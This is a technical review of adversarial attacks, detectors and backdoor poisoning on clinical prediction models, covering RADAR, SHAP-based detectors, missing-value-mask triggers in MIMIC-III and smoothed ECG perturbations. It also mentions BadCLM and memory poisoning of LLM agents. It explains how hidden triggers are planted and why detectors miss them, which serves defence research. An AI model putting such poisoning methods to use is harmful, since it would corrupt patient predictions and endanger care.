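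The results fit this account. *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023), the first author's dissertation, separates detections based on the record itself from those based on the classifier's output. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect from the record. The output revealed an attack mainly when the altered record came close to the decision boundary, even though its predicted class did not change. The entropy test, which accounted for most of the detection in 2020, therefore depends on this side effect, which an attack on the explanation need not have.

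The paper and the dissertation both describe the task as predicting death in hospital, but the dissertation also calls it heart failure prediction. The numbers of positive and negative records match the mortality dataset, so the reference to heart failure is probably a mistake.

### Rebuilding the record before explaining it

Because RADAR detected so few of these attacks, Razmi and colleagues tried to remove the perturbations instead. They passed every record through an autoencoder with RADAR's architecture, with no alarm or threshold, and calculated the explanation from the rebuilt version. The perturbations are sparse, so the autoencoder can estimate the original of each false value from the true values around it.

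They compared this defence with SmoothGrad, a method from image research that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the explanations. They took their settings, a noise level of 0.1 and 50 noisy copies of each record, from the original SmoothGrad work. In a test on 100 records, the autoencoder protected the explanations better on all three measures.

SmoothGrad was a convenient but undemanding baseline. It was designed for gradient-based explanations, and RETAIN's explanations don't use gradients. A noise level of 0.1 is also large for these data, approaching the largest changes in Sun and colleagues' typical attack. SmoothGrad adds noise to every entry, while the attack changes only a few, so the noise could distort the explanation as well as protect it.

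The test's measure of protection also has a problem. According to Razmi Marani, the test passed both the original and the attacked record through the autoencoder and compared the two resulting explanations. A close match shows that rebuilding removed the effect of the attack, but not that the explanation is still right for the patient. An autoencoder that turned every record into the same average patient would produce a perfect match, even though the explanation would be useless. The test would also need to compare the explanation of an original record before and after rebuilding.

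This matters most for patients whose condition changes suddenly. If lactate really rises sharply in one hour, an autoencoder may flatten the rise as noise, and the explanation would then leave out the measurement a doctor most needs. The attack in this test also did not account for the autoencoder, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

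### Later work

No other research group appears to have published a replication or refutation of RADAR or of the 2023 results. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues said they planned to test RADAR on other clinical models, such as those that predict readmission. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), a dissertation by RADAR's first author, repeats the original experiment with the same numbers. It also addresses readmission, but with a different detector called MATCH.

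MATCH compares two parts of a patient's record, the discharge summary and the numerical measurements. One network turns the text into a vector $F_1(m_1)$, and another turns the measurements into a vector $F_2(m_2)$. Two further networks, $p_1$ and $p_2$, learn to bring the vectors of the same patient close together. MATCH flags a patient if

$$\|p_1(F_1(m_1))-p_2(F_2(m_2))\|_2>\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold chosen from clean data. If someone edits the summary so that the patient seems healthier, the text should no longer agree with the measurements.

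The experiment used summaries from MIMIC-III and 90 measurements from the 120 hours before discharge. When attackers could change up to 16% of the words, MATCH detected more than 60% of the altered summaries. The false-alarm rate was about 20% for an attack that substitutes words and 30% for one that introduces misspellings. Adding a spelling check brought detection of the misspelling attack close to 100%, with almost no false alarms.

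MATCH assumes that the attacker can change only one of the two sources. In this experiment the measurements were the trusted source, so the results give little evidence about tampering with the time series that RADAR was built to protect. Comparing the two sources could still help there, because an attacker who falsifies a blood pressure reading may not be able to alter the nurse's note about it, and RADAR has no access to that note.

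Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) cite RADAR as earlier work in *ReLATE+* but do not run it. They test their own detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in a time series, on six datasets of recorded movement, such as gestures. The detector correctly identified 40 of 42 combinations of dataset and attack as fully attacked. Both errors involved DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes. On clean data, the detector flagged 3.7% to 12.2% of the recordings in five datasets and all of them in the sixth.

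*ROAST* (2026), whose data include MIMIC clinical records and two other medical datasets, compares detectors based on nearest neighbours, a one-class boundary and a generative model of time series. The nearest-neighbour and one-class detectors use settings suited to training data in which half of the records are attacked. The researchers kept these settings even for detectors trained only on untouched records, to make the comparison between training methods fair. Those detectors therefore treat roughly half of their normal training records as suspicious, so their false-alarm rates do not indicate what a hospital could expect from properly calibrated detectors.

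## Detecting attacks from a model's explanations

RADAR checks how well an autoencoder can rebuild a record and how the model classifies the result. Watson and Al Moubayed look for tampering in the explanation of a prediction. An attack like LAVA changes a few codes because the prediction depends on them. Those codes may be hard to find among thousands of zeros, but they could stand out in a list of what influenced the prediction.

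Watson and Al Moubayed presented the method in January 2021 as the first detector to work effectively on patient records. They don't cite RADAR, which appeared in 2020. They attribute the lack of earlier detectors mainly to temporal dependence and high dimensionality, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of either.

### How SHAP explains a prediction

The explanations come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features of the record. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from lactate and creatinine alone, and one patient has high values of both. The model's average prediction depends on which of the patient's values one knows. Here are some invented figures:

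| Known values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 |
| Creatinine only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Learning the lactate value first raises the predicted risk by 0.20, while learning it after creatinine raises the risk by 0.40. Lactate's SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.30. The same calculation gives creatinine 0.20. The two SHAP values add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk of 0.60 and the average of 0.10.

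With $M$ features, let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when one knows only the features in the set $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights treat every order of learning the features as equally likely.

Now suppose an attacker replaces the lactate value with a normal one, and the predicted risk falls to 0.20. If the average prediction given only the false lactate value is 0.08, lactate's SHAP value becomes −0.01. Creatinine's SHAP value falls from 0.20 to 0.11, even though its measurement is unchanged. A single false value can change the SHAP values of the true ones, which might help a detector find sparse perturbations.

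However, a real patient with normal lactate and high creatinine would have the same SHAP values, because these values depend only on the record and the model. The detector can work only if attacks produce patterns of SHAP values that are rare in unaltered records.

Exact SHAP values require too much computation for most records. With 62 features, the formula has $2^{61}$ terms for each feature, or about 2.3 billion billion. Even KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by sampling sets of features, is computationally infeasible for clinical time series, according to *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026).

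Watson and Al Moubayed used GradientSHAP, a faster approximation that averages the model's gradient at random points between the patient's record and reference records. They say their method supports any machine learning model, but GradientSHAP needs access to the gradient, which a hospital that buys predictions from a company might not have. For coded records, the random points include fractions of a diagnosis, which no real record contains.

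### The detectors

The supervised detector, SHAP-MLP, is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It learns to distinguish the SHAP values of clean records from those of attacked ones. Watson and Al Moubayed used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. For X-rays they also built SHAP-Conv, a convolutional network suited to images.

The other two detectors are autoencoders trained only on the SHAP values of clean cases. SHAP-AE compresses each explanation to 20 numbers and rebuilds it. SHAP-VAE is a variational autoencoder, which represents each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Like RADAR, both flag cases with a high reconstruction error, but they rebuild the explanation instead of the record.

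The autoencoders are trained without attacked cases, but training the complete detectors may have required them. In the paper, a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, finally sorts the reconstruction errors into clean and attacked, which requires training examples of both. The conference slides by Watson and Al Moubayed instead describe a one-class version that needs only clean cases. The paper's account seems more likely to match the reported experiments, because the paper also compares the support vector machine with logistic regression, which can't learn from one class alone.

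### The results

On both record datasets, the LAVA attack targeted RETAIN, which predicted death on MIMIC-III and hypertension on a Chinese dataset called Henan-Renmin. For X-rays, the target was a standard image network for detecting an enlarged heart. The X-ray attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient within an L-infinity limit, and Carlini–Wagner, which keeps the L2 norm of the perturbation small.

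Watson and Al Moubayed compared their detectors with kernel density and with ML-LOO, which removes one feature at a time and measures how far the prediction changes. The table gives each detector's accuracy:

| Detector | MIMIC-III, LAVA | Henan-Renmin, LAVA | X-rays, Carlini–Wagner | X-rays, PGD | X-rays, trained on PGD, tested on Carlini–Wagner | X-rays, trained on Carlini–Wagner, tested on PGD |
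|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 77% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-Conv | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP-AE | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP-VAE | 66% | 53% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

No single detector achieved everything the abstract reports, which is 77% accuracy on records, 88% on X-rays, an improvement of over 10% in all settings and the ability to handle new attacks without retraining. SHAP-MLP reached 77% on records but was almost useless against an unfamiliar attack on X-rays. SHAP-VAE reached 88% on X-rays and handled unfamiliar attacks on them, but it was slightly worse than kernel density on MIMIC-III and much worse on Henan-Renmin. Against a familiar attack on X-rays, SHAP-VAE beat kernel density by only one to five percentage points.

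Explanations improved on the older method for records only when the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on. Watson and Al Moubayed never tested a records detector on an attack absent from its training data, for example by training on LAVA and testing on a different attack on codes. Even the X-ray result covers a fairly easy kind of transfer, because PGD and Carlini–Wagner are both gradient attacks that can alter pixels across the whole image.

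ML-LOO would have been a useful comparison on records. Watson and Al Moubayed call it impractical for data with many features, such as X-rays, but they ran it on X-rays and not on records. On Henan-Renmin it would need only about 63 predictions per record, one for the full record and one with each feature removed in turn.

The kernel density baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.99 for kernel density on chest X-rays, which would normally allow an accuracy of about 95%. Here its accuracy was only 83% to 84%. The images and target networks were different, so the gap doesn't prove the baseline was faulty, but it does make a 10-point lead over that baseline on MIMIC-III less impressive.

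### Henan-Renmin is probably not longitudinal

Watson and Al Moubayed describe Henan-Renmin as records from 110,300 patients with 62 features each. *A Novel Deep Neural Network Model for Multi-Label Chronic Disease Prediction* appears to use the same data, with the same three diseases and the same number of records and features. It describes the records as 110,300 physical examinations of about 80,000 people, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. The features are four basic measurements and the results of blood, urine and liver tests.

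If the datasets are the same, most people have a single row of measurements and little or no history. LAVA was designed for sequences of codes, and Watson and Al Moubayed don't explain how they applied it to laboratory values.

The autoencoders did worse on this dataset than on MIMIC-III (53% against 65% and 66%), although it has fewer features and little or no temporal dependence. SHAP-MLP did slightly better and kernel density did equally well. These results don't support a rule that longer, larger records are harder to protect, though the two datasets also differ in the disease predicted and the type of data.

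### What an accuracy of 77% means here

Watson and Al Moubayed don't state what share of the records in their tests on patient data were attacked. The 2021 version of their paper says the detectors worked on balanced classes, but that statement is in the section on images and refers to "non-perturbed images and perturbed images". The tests on patient data probably used equal numbers of altered and unaltered records too, since LAVA can produce one altered version of each record. The paper gives no set sizes or false-alarm rates for these tests.

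With equal numbers of clean and attacked records, a detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate equals twice its accuracy, minus 100 percentage points. This difference is 54 points for SHAP-MLP on MIMIC-III but only 6 for the autoencoders on Henan-Renmin. With a difference of 6 points, an autoencoder that wrongly flagged 5% of clean records would catch 11% of attacked ones.

The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as an attack. In one place, the attacked class contains only altered cases. In another, SHAP-MLP is also meant to flag clean cases that the model misclassifies. RETAIN classified 81% of the original MIMIC-III records correctly. Under the second definition, 100 clean records and their 100 altered versions would therefore give 119 cases to flag and 81 to leave unflagged, so a detector that flagged everything would be 59.5% accurate. The autoencoders are meant to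 detect only deliberate changes, so their scores might not be comparable with SHAP-MLP's.

LAVA also failed on many of the records it altered. It reduced RETAIN's accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin. Assuming it never corrected a wrong prediction, it turned 38 of every 100 MIMIC-III predictions from right to wrong. A detector that flagged exactly those 38 altered records, and no clean ones, would catch every harmful attack but would be only 69% accurate on a test with equal numbers of clean and altered records, because the test includes the failed attacks.

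RETAIN, the model under attack, may have been weak. It was right 81% of the time, while a model that always predicted survival on MIMIC-III would be right about 88% of the time. Watson and Al Moubayed may have evened out the numbers of deaths and survivors before testing, but they don't say so.

### Why the X-ray comparison is misleading

Every detector did better on X-rays than on records against a familiar attack. Watson and Al Moubayed say this agrees with earlier evidence from Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues that records are more difficult. But both earlier studies tested only images, so they can't support a comparison with records.

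The experiment can't settle the question either, because it used different attacks on the records and the X-rays. LAVA makes as few changes as possible, while PGD can alter every pixel. PGD also reduced the image model's accuracy to 0%, so the X-ray detectors had no failed attacks to find. The target networks also differed, and any of these differences could account for some or all of the gap.

Watson and Al Moubayed acknowledge part of this problem. They argue that LAVA is harder to detect because it chooses its changes by saliency and so disturbs the SHAP values less. Their reason is doubtful, since PGD also follows the gradient and LAVA picks codes that the prediction is sensitive to. The small number of changed entries seems a more likely cause. They plot SHAP values before and after an attack only for X-rays, so how much an attack disturbs them on records remains unknown.

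A fairer test would use similar attacks on both kinds of data, either by changing a handful of pixels in each X-ray or by making many small changes to a grid of hourly measurements. RADAR's results on MIMIC-III also suggest that the type of data doesn't by itself determine how well detection works. Its detection rate of 90%, with a false-alarm rate between 5% and 15%, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 88% to 93%, at least as high as SHAP-VAE's best result on X-rays. But RADAR was tested on larger perturbations than an attacker would usually need, so this range overstates its accuracy against typical attacks.

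The X-ray experiments do show one problem that could also affect records. About 29% of the images showed an enlarged heart, but these accounted for 40% of the autoencoder detectors' errors. The error rate was about 1.6 times as high for patients with the condition as for those without it. The paper calls these errors missed attacks in one sentence and false alarms in the next. If they were false alarms, a detector with the same problem would wrongly flag the records of ill patients at a higher rate than those of other patients.

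### Whether explanations survive retraining

A hospital may retrain its model as new patients arrive. The new version can be just as accurate but rely on different features, so a detector trained on the old version's explanations may flag normal explanations as attacks.

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM, each from different random starting values, to predict death and classify patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention scores varied considerably between versions, and the models did not consistently focus on the same measurements at the same times. Similarly, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found especially unstable attention on diabetes data from MIMIC, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) found that attention varied more between training runs on diabetes data than on a text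 sentiment dataset.

Attention weights and SHAP values measure different things, though, so two networks with different attention weights could still respond to the features in the same way, which would give them similar SHAP values.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*. They trained copies of the same network with different random seeds or a different order of training data, then tested whether a classifier could identify which copy had produced a given set of SHAP values. Their consistency score is high when the copies are hard to tell apart. It was 0.59 for a diabetes task with 24 features, but only 0.024 for an LSTM-based model that predicted death on MIMIC-IV.

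The low score means the classifier could nearly always identify the copy. SHAP-MLP distinguished attacked from clean MIMIC-III records only 77% of the time. The models and databases differ, but retraining may well change the explanations more than LAVA does. Further checks suggested that the SHAP values described each copy faithfully, so the instability seems to come from the models, not errors in the explanations.

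This also explains how attention can be useful despite Yadav and Subbian's findings. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* considers attention effective when researchers use it properly, but the paper assesses whether an explanation is faithful to the model it explains, and two models can have different explanations that are both faithful.

Watson and colleagues also tried to make explanations more consistent by training ten networks together and penalising them when a classifier could tell their SHAP values apart. On MIMIC-IV, the score rose from 0.024 to 0.101, which is still low. On the diabetes task, it rose from 0.59 to 0.94, but the model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. They did not test whether more consistent explanations made attacks easier to detect.

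Variation between copies doesn't matter while the hospital keeps the same trained model. If the hospital retrains the model, it would have to recalibrate the detector. For a detector that needs only clean records, this means calculating new SHAP values and a new threshold. SHAP-MLP would also need new simulated attacks on the retrained model. Watson and Al Moubayed did not test either detector on a retrained model.

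Explanations can be unstable even without retraining. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction flips leaves the record near that boundary.

An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to keep the SHAP values normal. Watson and Al Moubayed propose adapting PGD and Carlini–Wagner to do this, but leave the experiment to future work. Razmi and colleagues later showed that small changes to a record can steer RETAIN's own explanations towards a chosen target, though they did not attack SHAP values. Watson and Al Moubayed have made their code public, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the record experiments in 2025 or 2026.

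## Backdoors that imitate normal time patterns or missing values

RADAR and the SHAP detectors are designed to detect records altered to fool a sound model. In a backdoor attack, the model itself is corrupt, because the attacker has added a trigger to a small share of the training records and given those records the wrong outcome. The model still makes normal predictions for patients whose records lack the trigger.

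An attack at prediction time often stops near the decision boundary, where RADAR's entropy test works best. A model with a backdoor may be confident about a triggered record, because it learned in training to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen label. For the same reason, it might matter less whether the attack changes a predicted death to a survival or the reverse. Sun and colleagues found predicted deaths harder to reverse than predicted survivals, but *BadCLM* (2024), an attack on models that read clinical notes, succeeded 90.3% of the time in both directions. The models' accuracy on clean notes was about 89% in both cases.

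### What a detector can inspect

A hospital that trains its own model can search the training data. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned examples tend to leave a trace in the features a network learns. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of record $x$, $\bar\phi$ their average over all records with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those records vary most. The suspicion score is

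$$s(x)=\bigl((\phi(x)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\bigr)^2 .$$

If the trigger shifts all poisoned records the same way, that shift can be the main source of variation, and the poisoned records then get the highest scores. In patient data, the main source could instead be the difference between conditions such as sepsis and stroke.

This method should find false deaths more easily than false survivals when fewer patients died than survived. Suppose that 13.5% of the training patients died. If an attacker relabels 2% of all records from survival to death, the poisoned records make up about 13% of the apparent deaths. If the attacker relabels 2% from death to survival, they make up only 2.3% of the apparent survivors. The same shift in features would therefore add about five times as much variance to the apparent deaths as to the apparent survivors.

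A hospital that buys a finished model may never see the training data. Neural Cleanse, described in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), examines the model instead. It reconstructs possible triggers, on the assumption that only a small change to an input is needed to make an infected model misclassify it. To identify unusually small triggers, it measures how far each class's trigger size lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median).

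This comparison doesn't work for a model that predicts only death or survival, because neither of two classes can stand out from the other. If the trigger sizes are 10 and 100, the median is 55 and both values are 45 away from it, which is exactly one median absolute deviation. Sizes of 54 and 56 are also each one median absolute deviation from their median.

The remaining option is to inspect the incoming record. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, a review, describes a method called STRIP, which repeatedly alters an input and checks how much the prediction changes. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the input. But a mortality model predicts survival for most patients, and a healthy patient's prediction might also stay the same after many alterations. STRIP could therefore raise false alarms on the model's most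 confident correct predictions.

### Changes that follow a patient's normal course

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models that predict death in hospital. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, each with 17 variables over 48 hours. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen prediction for records containing the trigger 97% of the time on average. The same poisoned data worked against logistic regression, an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network with no memory of earlier steps), so the attacker did not need to know which model the victim would train.

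The trigger is a small change to the measured values that matches each variable's covariance over time, meaning the way its values at different hours rise and fall together. Suppose that a standardised heart rate has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours, 0.81 between hours two apart, and so on. One perturbation raises all 48 values by 0.5 standard deviations. Another raises and lowers alternate values by the same amount. The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms can't tell the two apart, but the squared Mahalanobis distance can:

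| Perturbation | L1 | L-infinity | Squared Mahalanobis size | Average for a record after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| All hours up by 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 48.9 |
| Alternate hours up and down by 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 223.5 | 271.5 |

If heart rates follow a normal distribution, the squared distance for untouched records has a standard deviation of about 10, so the alternating change would be obvious but the uniform rise would not stand out from ordinary differences between patients. A test of single values would also miss the uniform rise, because half a standard deviation is unremarkable at any hour. The model can still learn the pattern because it appears repeatedly with the wrong outcome. An outlier test misses that association because it measures only how unusual each record is.

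A trigger that matches each variable's normal pattern over time may still disrupt the relationships between variables. For example, it might raise systolic pressure in hours when diastolic pressure falls. A detector that compares variables might catch this, but no one appears to have published such a test against the 2021 attack.

### Which values are missing

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of measured and missing values as the trigger. On average, 57% of the cells in these records are empty, so gaps alone do not look suspicious.

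A model uses the mask, which records which values are missing, because staff do not choose measurements at random. Doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect that a patient is in shock. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have a lactate result and 80 of them die, while 36 of the other 600 die. Even without looking at the test results, the risk of death is 20% for patients who had the test and 6% for those who did not. A model that receives the mask can learn this difference, but it can also learn a false rule about an arbitrary pattern of missing values.

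The attack reached a 98% success rate on the linear model with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, compared with 3% for the 2021 attack. If the researchers used the same 21,139 stays, 0.4% is fewer than 85 records. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives a similar order of magnitude for other medical models, 100 to 500 poisoned samples regardless of dataset size.

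These success rates count every triggered record that receives the chosen prediction, including any that the model would have misclassified anyway. The drop in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is stronger evidence of the attack's effect. With 2% or 5% of the data poisoned, AUPR fell by up to 0.45 on triggered records, and all four target models dropped below 0.115, the score of a random ranking.

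The average AUPR on clean records fell by only about 0.01, except in an attack that relabelled deaths as survivals in 5% of the training data. Since 13.5% of the training patients had died, this attack removed over a third of the examples of death and hurt the model's performance on clean records. A hospital might notice that drop, but the attack already worked well when it relabelled only 2% of the training data.

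Overall accuracy is an even weaker warning sign. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, reports an experiment in which flipping the outcome labels of a random 10% of MIMIC-III records lowered the accuracy of five out of six models by at most 2.3 percentage points. Two of the models had started at 88.5%, which is what a model would score by predicting survival for everyone if 11.5% of patients died. Accuracy can stay the same when a model starts out no better than that baseline.

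### What imputation hides

Imputation can make two different records look identical. In this invented example, a nurse recorded a heart rate of 88 in hour 1 and 92 in hour 3. In the altered version, someone has entered the same numbers again in hours 2 and 4:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate after imputation, both versions | 88 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Mask, original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
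| Mask, altered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that receives only the filled-in values cannot distinguish the versions, but a model that also receives the mask can. RADAR's test data had no mask, so a detector built the same way would miss this change. It might detect a deleted reading, because imputation then repeats the previous value and flattens the curve, but long flat stretches are normal in these data.

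The original chart may hold better evidence. To make an empty cell count as measured, the 2022 attack enters the value that imputation would have supplied. If the trigger and a patient's own pattern were unrelated and each left 57% of the 816 cells empty, about 200 cells would need such an entry. These entries would exactly repeat an earlier value or equal a software default, such as a diastolic pressure of 59. Some real measurements also repeat, especially coma scores, but 200 would be a lot. The real number would be lower, because normal patterns of missing values overlap.

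Joe and colleagues tested how well the trigger blends in by measuring the cosine similarity between 100 genuine masks, 100 random ones and 100 from a variational autoencoder trained on genuine masks. Of the pairs that combined a genuine mask with a generated one, 45% were more similar than the median genuine pair, and 81% exceeded the 25th percentile for genuine pairs. The generated masks therefore look nearly normal one at a time. The random masks looked much less like genuine ones.

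The attack gives every poisoned record the same mask. Two real patients would almost never match in all 816 cells, so a simple search for duplicates in the training data could expose the attack even though no single mask looks odd. The duplicated masks could then be used to screen incoming patients. Joe and colleagues did not test this. They conclude that a manual inspector would be very unlikely to notice the trigger, but they did not ask anyone to inspect the records.

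An attacker could vary the mask, but would then need to poison more of the training data. Joe and colleagues say the 2021 attack needed more poisoned data because its trigger was not constant and was therefore harder for a model to learn. Repeating the same trigger reduces the amount of poisoned data needed, but it also gives a detector a pattern to find. In their 2022 paper, Joe and colleagues describe triggers that alter values as relatively easy to detect, but they compare the two attacks only by success rate, not by how easily each can be detected.

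Another experiment restricted the backdoor to patients who weighed over 80 kg. The researchers also had to put the trigger in lighter patients' records and keep their correct outcomes, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger in that group. Targeting one group makes the damage harder to see in a model's overall results, but it requires more records with the same mask, which a search for duplicates would catch more easily.

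Leaving the mask out of the model would weaken the attack, as Joe and colleagues acknowledge. It would also discard the clinical information in which tests clinicians chose to order.

### Defences on other tables and time series

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a backdoor detector on longitudinal hospital records. Recent work on medical data mostly concerns other formats. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), for example, combines searching for a spectral trace with grouping a network's internal activations, but applies both to healthcare images. The closest evidence for records comes from non-medical tables and time series.

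Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested triggers that set three columns to their most common values. Each value was ordinary, but no clean row contained all three. A trigger in patient records can likewise pass every check of single values. The detection method Spectral Signatures separated most poisoned rows from clean ones on all but one dataset. It mostly failed when the researchers instead chose the values most common among rows of the target class, rather than in the whole table. On a dataset of forest types, the poisoned rows still stood out, but some untouched classes showed a similar pattern, so a defender could have flagged the wrong rows.

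Repairing the model with Fine-Pruning, which removes units that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the model, worked better in the one case tested. It cut a single-column trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy on clean data fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. The retraining step used 20,000 rows known to be clean, about as many records as the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark contains. The defender also has to guess when to stop removing units, because only the attacker knows how well the trigger still works. *CatBack*, a later attack on tabular data, evaded Fine-Pruning, Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse and common outlier tests.

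Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 defences to models that forecast traffic, weather and electrical equipment readings. Three of the defences inspect incoming data. Their AUC against BackTime, an attack that tailors the trigger to each input, was close to guessing or worse:

| Detector | Traffic | Weather | Electrical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
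| TeCo | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Methods that filter the training data also achieved little. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the attacker altered only 30% of the variables and the detectors judged all variables together. If a trigger in five of a record's 17 variables raised each one's suspicion score by 2, the average across all 17 would rise by only 0.6. TimeGuard therefore selects trustworthy training data separately for each variable. Against BackTime on the traffic data, it increased the average distance between the model's forecasts and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, and the error on clean data rose by about 2.5%.

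Dilution could protect a trigger limited to a few vital signs, but it should matter less for the 2022 attack, whose mask covers all 17 variables. Nguyen and colleagues also found that defences looking for unusual training errors failed, partly because forecasting models learn from overlapping windows of one long series and predict continuous values. This weakness may not carry over to mortality models, which usually learn from separate stays with one of two outcomes.

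For text, *SCOUT* (2025) looks for words with an unusually strong influence on a prediction, an idea close to the one behind the SHAP detectors. It detected triggers made of words that fit the context. *SCOUT* cites healthcare as a motive, but the benchmark data it names are film reviews and news. A similar method might reveal a model that relies heavily on a few cells of the mask, though a trigger spread over 816 cells could leave each one with little influence.

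*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also uses MIMIC-III, but it studies an attack that poisons the stored memory of a language model that answers questions about records, rather than training data. An earlier version of the attack had succeeded 70% of the time under idealised conditions. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries.

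### Deleting values without a trigger

Attackers can also use missing values to distort an analysis without a backdoor. *Deception by Omission* (2023) considers an attacker who only deletes entries, in a setting where a defender could detect changed values, to distort which variables appear to cause which. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024) extends the attack to common ways of handling missing data. The attack made statistically significant variables appear insignificant by removing less than 20% of the values in real datasets, including one on housing in California.

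Such deletions are hard to detect because the evidence disappears with the values. If someone deletes mostly high lactate results, the remaining ones look like those of a healthier group of patients. The same data could arise if doctors had ordered fewer tests, and in general no calculation on the remaining values can separate the two explanations. The 2023 paper leaves defence as an open question. For hospital data, one possible check is to compare the research dataset with the laboratory's own log of the tests it ran.

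## Attack detection on heart tracings and glucose readings

The missing-value backdoor works because hospital records have many gaps. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and continuous glucose monitors produce few gaps because they take readings at fixed intervals, hundreds of times a second for an ECG and about every five minutes for glucose. Almost every number the model receives is therefore a real measurement. If hospital records are hard to protect because of irregular sampling and imputation, attacks on these signals should be easier to detect.

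### Smoothing away the jagged edges

PGD, the attack that Watson and Al Moubayed ran on X-rays, leaves visible marks on an ECG. At each step it moves every sample of the tracing up or down by the same amount $\alpha$:

$$x_i=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\bigl\{x_{i-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\bigr\}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, and the clipping enforces the L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to each sample separately, so one sample can rise by the full $\varepsilon$ while the next falls by the same amount. On a smooth tracing, this produces small square steps that do not occur in a real heartbeat.

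Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found a way around the problem. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. Their attack averages each value of the perturbation $\theta$ with its neighbours before adding it to the tracing:

$$x_{adv}=x+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta * K(s_i,\sigma_i).$$

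Each kernel $K$ is a set of weights that shrink with distance from the centre, and $*$ means taking the weighted average at every sample. The researchers used five kernels, between 5 and 19 samples wide. The narrowest has weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05, with these effects:

| Perturbation before smoothing | After smoothing with the narrowest kernel |
|---|---|
| Alternating +10 and −10 | Alternating +0.2 and −0.2 |
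| A single +10 among zeros | 0.5, 2.4, 4.0, 2.4, 0.5 |
| +10 throughout | +10 throughout |

Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation might cancel the changes that fool the model. The attack therefore smooths the perturbation during the search, so that it finds gradual changes that still fool the model.

The target was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorted recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The data came from a public competition in 2017 and consisted of 8,528 recordings of 9 to 60 seconds, a tenth of which were used for testing. The network averaged 88% accuracy on the three rhythm classes. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

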